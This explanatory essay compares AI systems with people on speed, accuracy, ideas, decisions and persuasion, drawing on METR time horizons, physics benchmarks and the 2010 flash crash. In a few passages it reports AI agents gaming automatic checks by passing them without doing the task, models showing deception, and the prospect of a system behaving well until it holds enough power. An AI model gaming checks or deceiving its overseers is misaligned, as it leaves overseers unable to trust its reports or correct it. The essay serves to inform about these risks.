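# How AI systems could outperform humans in speed, ideas, decisions and persuasion, and the risks of each

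## What it means for an AI system to outperform people

The physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* (The Independent, 1 May 2014) that no physical law stops matter from computing in more advanced ways than the human brain does. They imagined machines that could outwit financial markets, invent more than human researchers, manipulate people better than political leaders can and build weapons beyond human understanding. The recent advances they cited were self-driving cars, a computer that won the quiz show Jeopardy! and phone assistants such as Siri.

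Researchers now run experiments on much of what the four could only imagine. They compare AI systems with people on speed, accuracy, idea generation, decision quality and persuasion. Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, fair or unfair. Manipulation is the unfair kind, which works by deceiving people, exploiting their weaknesses or bypassing their judgement. Most of the systems tested are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. Some only answer questions, while others work as AI agents, taking a series of actions with tools such as a browser or a code editor.

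### Where a machine advantage could come from

*Superintelligence 5*, a chapter summary for an online reading group, outlines the best-known division of superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom made in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and does best on jobs that can be split into parts. A quality superintelligence manages intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, much as people manage work that other animals cannot. Which kind helps most depends on the task. In the summary's example, someone who worked at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one. Bostrom thought that each kind could eventually produce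 the others, so they differ only in what they can do directly.

Bostrom expected machines to outperform people partly for physical reasons. Electronic components can run about ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster. People can also copy software at will and edit it without damage, which they can't do with brains.

Two years before the book, *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) gave a more detailed list under four headings: hardware, self-improvement, co-operation and human handicaps. Under hardware, even a small advantage in speed adds up, since a mind that thinks 10% faster gains more than an extra month every year. But adding processors does not always add speed. By Amdahl's law, if a fraction *f* of a job can run in parallel, then *n* processors speed it up by a factor of 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).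 If 90% of the job can run in parallel, a thousand processors make it slightly less than ten times faster, because the remaining 10% takes as long as before. The extra processors can still let a mind handle a larger problem in the same time, or weigh more considerations at once.

Self-improvement covers a mind that rewrites its own algorithms, builds special-purpose modules or removes boredom and fatigue. The advantages in co-operation start with the ability to copy a mind. A person needs two or three decades of upbringing before doing much productive work, while a copy of a trained program needs only a machine to run on, and copies might share skills and goals without the conflicts that divide human groups. Human handicaps include biases. People often swap a hard question for an easy one, such as when they are asked how much a company will grow and answer with how fast it has been growing.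 They also hold some beliefs because they are socially useful. A mind free of such biases might reason better and, Sotala added, might exploit them in people.

Sotala called the extent of these advantages an open question. Copying requires enough hardware, and nearly all the advantages outside the hardware category require minds that are easy to modify. Sotala also listed a possible disadvantage, which is that AI systems might start without a good model of human behaviour. That concern is weaker now because language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing.

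Bostrom and Sotala described minds that did not yet exist. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Where AI Provides Value*, worked from products already in use and named four dimensions on which AI can outperform people: speed, scale, scope and sophistication. AI software sharpens blurred images fast enough for video, while people do this well but far too slowly. It targets advertisements on millions of web pages at once. A chatbot writes essays, poems and code on any subject, and although a specialist may beat it at any one of these, no single person could beat it at all of them. AlphaFold2 predicts the shapes of proteins by accounting for more interacting factors than a person could trace.

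The security expert Bruce Schneier had used parts of this list for years. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance* (2018), he credited computers with speed, scale and scope. By the time of Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers*, he had added sophistication and was using the list to warn about AI systems that find loopholes in financial, political and social systems.

The four areas of speed, ideas, decisions and persuasion deliberately leave out accuracy. Schneier and Sanders argued that an AI system can take over a job without doing it better than a person if it is good and fast, or adequate and available everywhere. They also argued that a large enough change of degree can change the task itself. High-frequency trading, for example, has strategies and risks that ordinary trading does not.

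The three lists cut across the four comparisons roughly like this:

| Comparison | Bostrom | Sotala | Schneier and Sanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed and accuracy | Speed | Faster hardware, no fatigue | Speed, scale |
| Ideas | Collective, quality | Many trains of thought at once, shared skills | Scale, scope |
| Decisions | Quality | More factors considered, fewer biases | Sophistication |
| Persuasion | Collective, quality | Better communication, use of human biases | Scale, scope |

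Some advantages in one row also help in another. For instance, fast recall can raise a persuader's claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims (true or not) in one conversation. Other advantages depend on something outside the system. A thousand ideas are much more useful to someone who has a verifier, because otherwise somebody has to read them all. A verifier is an easy and reliable check of whether an answer is right, such as a proof checker or a software test.

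### Compared with whom

All of these lists leave open which people the machine has to beat. This comparison group, called the human baseline, may be average people, experts, teams, or people who use AI themselves. The choice of task also matters. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that this reveals remarkably little about its ability to practise law, because the exam stresses subject knowledge, which language models are good at retrieving, over practical skills that are harder to test.

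Comparisons between AI systems and people should also include time and money. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) points out in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of superforecasters, people selected for their unusually accurate forecasts in tournaments, costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An AI system that only matched the team's accuracy would still be far more useful to someone who needed an answer the same day. Researchers often build time into their measures of AI agents. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured in the hours a skilled person would need.

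Whether an AI system outperforms people can also depend on whether the people may use AI. In chess, the computer Deep Blue beat the best human player in the 1990s. For a while afterwards, according to *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World* (2025), an essay on Schneier's website, a good player with a good computer could beat either one alone, so computers outperformed only people who played unaided. Now the best computer beats players with or without a computer's help, and the essay predicts that many fact-based tasks will follow the same pattern.

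Uplift studies measure how much better people do a task with AI help than without it. A system can greatly improve a beginner's performance and still do the task worse than an expert, so an uplift result cannot show whether AI outperforms people.

### The argument that people are already near the limit

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor wrote *AI as Normal Technology* for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. It contains the most developed case against expecting AI to leave people far behind, and the case begins with the baseline. Modern people differ little in biology from their distant ancestors and can do vastly more, because they have better knowledge and better tools. AI is one of the tools. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. (They also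 separate a system's capability from its power, which raises a further dispute.)

Narayanan and Kapoor grant that people have limits, especially in speed, and that this is why machines dominate chess. A person teamed with a chess computer can hardly do better than defer to it. But most work does not require long, fast calculation or very quick reactions. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep control of the overall system. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that there are "relatively few real-world cognitive tasks" in which human limits matter so much that AI can far surpass human performance.

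For many other tasks they offer a different reason, irreducible error, which is the part of a prediction error that no forecaster could remove because the outcome is partly random. The Brier score, the usual measure of forecasting skill, illustrates this. It is the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), averaged over many questions, so lower is better. If an event has a true probability *p* and a forecaster states *q*, the expected score is (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). Skill can reduce only the first term. For an event with a 70% chance, a perfect forecaster has an expected score of 0.21, someone who says 60% has 0.22, and someone who says 50% has 0.25. If trained people already score close to 0.21 on questions like this, a machine can improve on them very little.

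Narayanan and Kapoor predicted from this that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at two tasks. The first is forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. The second is persuading others to act against their own self-interest.

Narayanan and Kapoor admitted that they did not know how much to allow for minor human failings, such as poor calibration in forecasters (stating 90% for things that happen 70% of the time) or limited patience in persuaders. In judging persuasion, they also gave a lot of weight to whether people were persuaded to act against their own interests. They criticised an earlier study, *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, in which some participants merely reported whether they believed a claim and others gave up at most a £20 bonus to charity, which people often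 do of their own accord. They argued that success in such tests is weak evidence that AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous. An experiment that changes participants' opinions without requiring them to give anything up therefore does not refute the persuasion prediction.

Alexander objected that evolution on the African savanna never selected people for low Brier scores, so there is no reason to think people reached the best score possible. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they had never meant a biological limit. Irreducible error can change over time. Better polling and better training both improve election forecasts, and AI may improve both, which would help human forecasters as well as machines. They deny that forecasting resembles chess, where a huge amount of computation gives a decisive edge. They think expert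 teams with relatively simple tools can extract nearly all the predictive information in the data.

This reply is fair, but it combines a claim about the world with a choice of baseline. Forecasting tournaments can test whether trained people are close to the best possible result, but not whether people with AI help are the right baseline. If that help includes the newest frontier model, the model can hardly ever win by much, because people can copy its answer. It would win only where they changed the answer for the worse. The forecasting prediction avoids this problem because it specifies *simple* automated tools, and a frontier model is not one. Read that way, the prediction can be proved wrong, and there is now some evidence against it. Alexander reported that by November 2026 AI forecasters equalled or beat top human performance on traditional forecasting questions. Whether they beat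 it "meaningfully" depends on the margin.

The idea of irreducible error applies less well to persuasion, because a persuader is trying to change an outcome rather than predict it, so there is no random error left over in the same sense. The nearest equivalent would be self-interest that no message can shift. How much of it there is remains an empirical question, which the forecasting argument doesn't answer.

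Narayanan and Kapoor's wider framework would still hold if either prediction proved wrong, since most of it concerns how slowly organisations put new technology to use. In July 2026, Narayanan (2026) still argued in the talk *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The talk ended with a vision of human and AI "co-superintelligence".

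### How an advantage turns into harm

An AI system can outperform people at something without hurting anyone. When it does cause harm, the harm can result from misuse or misalignment, or it can be damage that nobody intends. Hawking and his co-authors were referring to the first two when they wrote that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, and its long-term impact on whether anyone can control it.

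Misuse is harm that people do on purpose with an AI system. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a phishing attack, in which a criminal uses AI to find an employee's personal details on social media and then write them a convincing email. Each step is innocent by itself, and a request for a persuasive email looks the same to a model whether it is for fraud or marketing. They conclude that the main defences have to be outside the model, in email filters, browsers and staff training. Misuse can also move faster than AI's effects on the economy. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) acknowledges that an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything, so the danger depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

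Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend, which can happen without ill will on anyone's part. Sotala thought the crucial risk was a group of digital minds with goals very different from humanity's and more "optimization power", a general ability to achieve goals that includes allies and resources as well as intelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor regard the catastrophic version as speculative. They argue that a system has to prove itself on lesser decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones, and that a system that took its orders absurdly literally would fail at that stage. However, a system could pass that stage by behaving well only until it had enough power to stop. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they treat it as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it.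 How justified their confidence is depends partly on whether overseers can keep up with the systems they oversee.

AI systems can also cause harm without an attacker or a wayward goal, sometimes by accident. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. One of the inputs in its training data was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so during testing the tool had been using evidence that a doctor already suspected the condition.

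Other unintended damage is gradual, as people lose influence over decisions that are still formally theirs. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if a person has to approve every action of a fast system, most of the benefit of automation disappears, and either the person starts approving actions without checking them or a less careful rival wins the business. Automation complacency, the tendency to check a machine less carefully the more reliable it appears, also weakens human influence. Users stay alert with a tool that is wrong one time in ten, but probably not with one that is wrong one time in ten thousand, so they may well miss its rare errors.

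## Speed and accuracy: how fast AI systems work and how often they are right

### Fast hardware and fast thinking

AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reprints Bostrom's argument that machines have a physical speed advantage over brains. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres a second or less, while processors can communicate by light at 300 million metres a second. Because neurons are slow, anything a brain does in under a second can involve little more than a hundred sequential steps, and brains compensate by doing many things in parallel. Slow signals also limit a brain's size. If any two parts must be able to exchange a signal and a reply within a hundredth of a second, a brain has to fit into about a tenth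 of a cubic metre, while an electronic system could be as big as a dwarf planet.

None of this translates directly into faster thinking. A processor does very little work in one cycle, while a brain has nearly 100 billion neurons working at once. Bostrom wrote in 2014 that the brain's total computing power still compared well with that of digital computers. A language model also needs billions of calculations to produce each token (a word or part of a word), and it must finish one token before it can work out the next.

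*FrontierPhysics* (2026), which tests AI agents on physics research from start to finish, gives an idea of the actual rate. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its highest effort setting, averaged 1.73 hours and about 180,000 tokens per task, or 29 tokens a second. A token averages roughly three quarters of an English word, so this is about 1,300 words a minute, including the time the agent spent waiting for its programs to run. People speak at around 150 words a minute, so the model is about nine times as fast as a person talking, far less than ten million times.

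Better models don't always finish sooner. In the same test, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, took 0.42 hours per task at its "xhigh" setting and 0.97 hours at "max". GPT-6 Astra took 1.24 and 1.73 hours. Much of the extra time goes into reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. Each written step lets it do more computation in sequence, which usually makes the answer more accurate, so developers have in effect traded some speed for accuracy.

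*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (September 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on problems it had to answer immediately, without written reasoning. It got about half of them right at a difficulty that would probably take a person 15 to 40 minutes, though the figure could be as low as 8 minutes or as high as an hour. The range is wide because most of the problems were too easy for the model. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected models to reach 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. This is probably the clearest case of a machine thinking faster, rather than writing faster, because the model can't write out its steps.

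### Many copies at once

A company can also run many copies of a model side by side, which gets more work done in a day but doesn't make any single piece of work finish sooner. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a thousand one-hour maths problems do not add up to a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people or a thousand copies could each take one. METR contrasts this with debugging a complicated system, where extra copies help much less because each fix uncovers new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

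People who work with agents already use both kinds of speed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) describes researchers who use coding agents all day, often in several sessions at once. Copies can also attempt the same problem many times, which helps when a verifier can pick out the attempt that worked. In conversation, copies can't help one another, so writing speed matters more. A chatbot can make more claims in a few minutes than a person could.

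How many copies of an AI system someone can run depends mostly on the price. In FrontierPhysics, an average task cost $26.91 with GPT-6 Astra at the highest setting and $5.33 with GPT-6.1 Sol, which took about as long. Half of Astra's tasks cost less than $15.24, but one in twenty cost over $90 and one in twenty took more than five hours.

Older models can cost far less. GPT-5.6 Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, averaged $0.68 a task at its highest setting in the same test. A user could run about 40 copies of Luna for the price of one copy of GPT-6 Astra, but that is good value only for work Luna can do well.

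### When only part of a job gets faster

Most jobs include some work that AI does not speed up. If AI makes a fraction *f* of a job, measured by the time it takes now, *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, with the speedup from AI in place of the number of processors.

If an agent can do nine hours of a ten-hour job 100 times faster, those nine hours shrink to about five and a half minutes. The remaining hour still takes an hour, so the whole job runs about 9 times faster. An infinitely fast agent would only raise this to 10 times. If the agent could do just half of the job, the gain would be slightly less than a factor of 2. In the first example, if somebody then spent an hour checking the agent's work, the job would take a little over two hours and the gain would fall from about 9 times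 to less than 5.

OpenAI's researchers write code faster and run more experiments than before, but the company says its overall research progress probably won't speed up as much, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

The formula assumes that *f* stays the same, but in practice it can change in either direction. Agents may learn to do part of the slow remainder. If they could do 99% of the ten-hour job instead of 90%, it would run about 50 times faster, so automating the last few per cent adds more speed than automating everything before them. Bottlenecks may also appear later. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a recent doubling or so in the speed of AI research rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but not a later shortage of computing power.

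### How errors add up over a long task

An agent that works for an hour or two takes many steps. GPT-6 Astra used its tools 194 times in an average FrontierPhysics task. If each step succeeds with probability *r*, and a single failure ruins the result, then *n* steps all succeed with probability *rⁿ*. An agent that is 99% reliable per step completes 100 steps only 37% of the time, while one that is 99.9% reliable completes them 90% of the time. To have even odds of completing 194 steps, an agent would need to be 99.6% reliable at each one. Real agents are slightly less fragile because they can notice a mistake and go back, but the way errors compound explains why a model that seems almost perfect on short questions can still fail at long projects.

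METR's time horizon is the most widely used measure of how far an agent gets. METR pays skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks as quickly as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times becomes the length of the task. An agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

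log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the task's length in human time, and *α* and *β* are numbers chosen to fit the data. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, which is 2^(*α*/*β*). It measures how hard a task the agent can do, not how long the agent can keep running. METR adds that when agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people, mainly because they take fewer actions and have less to look up.

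Horizons have grown very fast. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes, meaning it could do about half of the tasks that take a person that long. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, recalled in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later with a horizon of about 12 hours. In January 2026 Cotra had predicted that the best model at the end of the year would reach 24 hours, but by March she thought this was much too low. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. In March 2025 METR had put the doubling time at seven months, or about a threefold increase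 each year. METR's latest results are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026).

### How far to trust the horizons

These figures are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using in mid-2026. Its November update added far longer tasks.

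The human times are also uncertain. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, it had times from real human attempts for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 29% of all 228 tasks relied on an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. Agents can also cheat by passing the automatic check without doing the task. METR looks for such runs, and people then review them. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) reported that the measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated suspect runs.

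The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more trustworthy than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

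Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, raise a different problem, which is how much progress a doubling represents. They estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for an AI system rises with the time a person needs. Difficulty rose fairly steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their model also predicted held-out results better than METR's did. They don't dispute the exponential trend, but some of the early doublings represent less progress than they appear to on the chart.

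### From half right to nearly always right

Few people would hand important work to an agent that fails half the time, so it matters how quickly the horizon shrinks when the required success rate goes up. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed a simple answer in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human time. Its success rate then falls with length in the way that a radioactive substance decays:

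success = 2^(−*t*/*T*₅₀)

*T*₅₀ is the 50% horizon, which acts as a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The longest task an agent can do at a success rate *p* is *T*₅₀ × log₂(1/*p*). An agent with a 16-hour horizon at 50% therefore has a horizon of about 5 hours at 80% and about 14 minutes at 99%.

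The model fitted METR's early data well for such a simple model. It predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Across six agents, Ord judged the fit roughly as good as that of METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable number.

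In METR's data, people's success rate fell more slowly on longer tasks than a constant risk of failure would predict. They succeeded about half the time at tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant risk would leave them with about 6% at 12 hours, but they were still above 20%. They may have been better than AI systems at catching their own mistakes. The slower decline could also be a statistical illusion, since mixing strong and weak performers makes a group's success rate fall slowly even if each person's risk is constant.

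Ord has since dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepted a new analysis of METR's data that adds a second number, *k*, to the formula, so that success = 2^(−(*t*/*T*₅₀)^*k*). The risk of failure stays constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is lower. Every model had a *k* below 1, with most near 0.6, and people had a *k* of about 0.37.

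A lower *k* helps with long tasks and hurts with short ones. Take a 64-hour task, which is four times a 16-hour horizon. The constant-risk formula gives an agent a 6% chance, a *k* of 0.6 gives it 20%, and a person with the same horizon and a *k* of 0.37 would have 31%. For high success rates on short tasks the correction goes the other way, and it is drastic:

| Success rate needed | Longest task at constant risk | Longest task with *k* = 0.6 |
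|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 90% | 2.4 hours | 42 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |

The last row is close to guesswork. METR's curve fits the data slightly better than the version with *k*, but gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord slightly prefers the version with *k* because it seems more plausible in advance, but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". METR does not publish 99% horizons. Measuring one would require a large number of very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks would spoil the result. METR expects 99% horizons to grow at about the same rate as the 50% and 80% horizons, which have grown at about the same rate as each other. Even so, estimates of what AI agents can do at the success rates that serious work demands depend mostly on the choice of curve.

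### Results against experts

More direct evidence exists for short, well-defined expert work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations from specialists across theoretical physics, each with an answer that was easy to check and hard to guess. A typical calculation would take a world expert about a day or less without AI, and someone from a neighbouring speciality considerably longer. Many were variations on published work. One, for instance, was to calculate a quantity in a four-dimensional model of a black hole, when the literature covers the five-dimensional case. A physicist would find the published paper, adapt its equations and write a program to solve them.

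The researchers gave five agents the problems without hints, and cut off most tasks that ran for more than eight hours. GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web, got 49 of the 50 right for an average of $2.33 each. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 46 for $4.81 each, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash got 34. Two Chinese models with freely downloadable weights got 27 and 21. Astra seemed at first to have made several more mistakes, but when the specialists rechecked their own solutions to those problems, they found that their solutions were wrong and Astra's answers were right.

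Astra failed only one question, which no agent solved. The agents had to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and solving it required reading the question's terms somewhat loosely. Without web search, Astra and Opus both scored 46. Many of the problems need formulas from particular papers, so the researchers concluded that the models have memorised much of the physics literature.

Chandra and colleagues think some frontier models may already be better than the best human researchers at concrete calculations. The evidence is good but indirect. No group of physicists worked through the same 50 problems, so the comparison relies on the specialists' estimates of how long the work would take and on the errors in their own solutions. Each agent also attempted the full set only once, and with 50 problems, a score of 98% is compatible with a true rate of about 90%. Some of the specialists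 had used AI tools, so the researchers couldn't rule out that a few answers had leaked.

Physicists also have to choose a theory and a question worth asking before they can calculate anything, and the researchers found current agents poor at changing direction when a problem proves too hard. The partial speed-up formula therefore applies here too. Cutting a calculation from a day to minutes doesn't speed up the whole research project by the same factor.

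OpenAI's GDPval, a test from September 2025, covers a much wider range of work and compares AI systems with people directly. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own jobs. Other professionals then compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied in just under 48% of the comparisons, and in December 2025 OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2. Both figures count ties in the model's favour, and each task comes with all its files and instructions, which real assignments often do not.

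### Why accuracy is so uneven

The same model can be excellent at one task and poor at another that looks very similar, which a single overall score would not show. In *PHYRD* (2026), a test of reproducing and extending physics research, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9 out of 9 on a task in quantum physics and 2 out of 6 on one in high-energy physics. DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 4 out of 6 on the same high-energy physics task, but 1 out of 4 on an astrophysics task where GPT-5.6 Sol got full marks.

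One cause is how developers train models. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This works well in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answer, but badly where success is vague or takes months to show. METR's November tests included some tasks where success is hard to judge. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

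Another cause is that tasks that are hard for people are not always hard for machines. Ord's 2025 essay mentions simple spatial reasoning problems that people solve in moments but AI systems get wrong, and rote mathematics that takes a person a long time but a machine almost none. The time a task takes a person is therefore only a rough guide to how difficult it will be for an AI system. METR expects time horizons to differ by several powers of ten across all economically valuable work.

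OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) shows that the performance of the company's own agents varies widely even within AI research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved checking on a model's training, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model. All this work takes place in one company, with similar staff and the same tools.

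### Accuracy on tests and accuracy in use

Udinmwen also reported that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. On METR's tests, GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. If that figure refers to a 50% success rate, as METR's headline numbers normally do, the tasks that AI systems complete about half the time are more than ten times as long in tests as in actual use.

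*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Ramez Naam, 2026) makes a similar comparison at 80% success. Naam used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, to estimate a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models at the start of September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The gap is partly because those companies were not using the best models on the index. For comparable models, the horizons based on the index were still 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' estimates.

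Those ratios probably exaggerate the problem. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation, not a METR measurement. Naam also discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible, which strongly affects an 80% horizon. If a fifth of the requests people give an agent are impossible, because a file is missing or the idea behind them is wrong, no agent can reach 80% on tasks of any length. But the 50% figures differ by a factor of ten or more, and impossible tasks could explain that only if they were very common.

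METR says its tasks are easier than real work because they are self-contained, clearly described and scored by a program. Most jobs involve dealing with other people and pursuing goals that no program can check. METR's human testers are also new to each task, so a task that takes them two hours might take much less time for someone who already knows the project. An agent that matches these testers may still be far behind a regular employee.

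Automatic scoring also overstates how well agents perform. METR found that their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed the automatic checks on SWE-bench, a well-known test made from real programming problems. They rejected the changes mainly for poor quality and for ignoring a project's conventions, problems that a program will miss if it only tests whether the code runs correctly.

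Tests can also understate how useful agents are in practice. Users normally read the first attempt and ask for corrections, which Chandra and colleagues believe would considerably improve even the weakest agents in their study. How much this helps depends on the kind of mistakes an agent makes. In METR's tests of a GPT-5 agent on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its 50% horizon, the agent always succeeded at about a third of the tasks, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying the tasks it always fails wastes time, but users who have learned which ones those are can avoid them.

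Mistakes may also become harder to see as models improve. In TheoPhysEval, some of the weaker models' errors would have been obvious to an expert, such as using a five-dimensional formula in a four-dimensional problem without changing it. Claude Opus 5.5 made fewer and subtler errors. In one case it took its starting values from a relevant paper, although the question had given different ones. A physicist who checked the method would have found nothing wrong with it.

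## Risks from systems that act faster and err less often than their overseers

Speed and accuracy can each make a system harder to oversee. A fast system can finish doing damage before anyone responds, and a system that rarely makes mistakes gives people little practice at catching them. The best-documented cases of such rapid damage come from stock markets, where fairly simple trading programs have acted faster than people for decades.

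### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within 36 minutes. Staff of two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published the official account that September. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official timeline and adds its own analysis of the trading records.

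At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The fund used a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High volume often means there are plenty of buyers, but it can also mean that fast traders are passing the same contracts back and forth. The program did not distinguish between the two, so it sold faster as volume rose.

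Meanwhile, the number of contracts that buyers stood ready to take fell from about 100,000 in the morning to 15,000 at 2:40 and 1,000 a few minutes later, according to *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC adviser. By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading in it for five seconds. That was too short for anyone to diagnose the problem, but prices steadied when trading resumed, and the E-mini rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

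Many individual shares kept falling. Trading firms had set their own automatic limits, which took effect at different times, and their staff could not tell whether the prices they saw were real or a data fault. Many firms stopped trading. Procter & Gamble was down 23% at one point and 36% a minute later because, as Berman noted, there were not $25 million of buy orders for it in the whole market at the smaller discount. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. The SEC then spent three months assembling and analysing the data on share trading.

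Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. These traders habitually buy or sell the last few contracts at a given price just before slower traders can. In a calm market this makes the price change a few milliseconds sooner, but in a falling market it adds to the fall.

### Knight Capital in 2012

Knight Capital, a broker, accounted for about a tenth of trading in American shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the SEC's settlement order, traces the firm's failure to code that it had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers.

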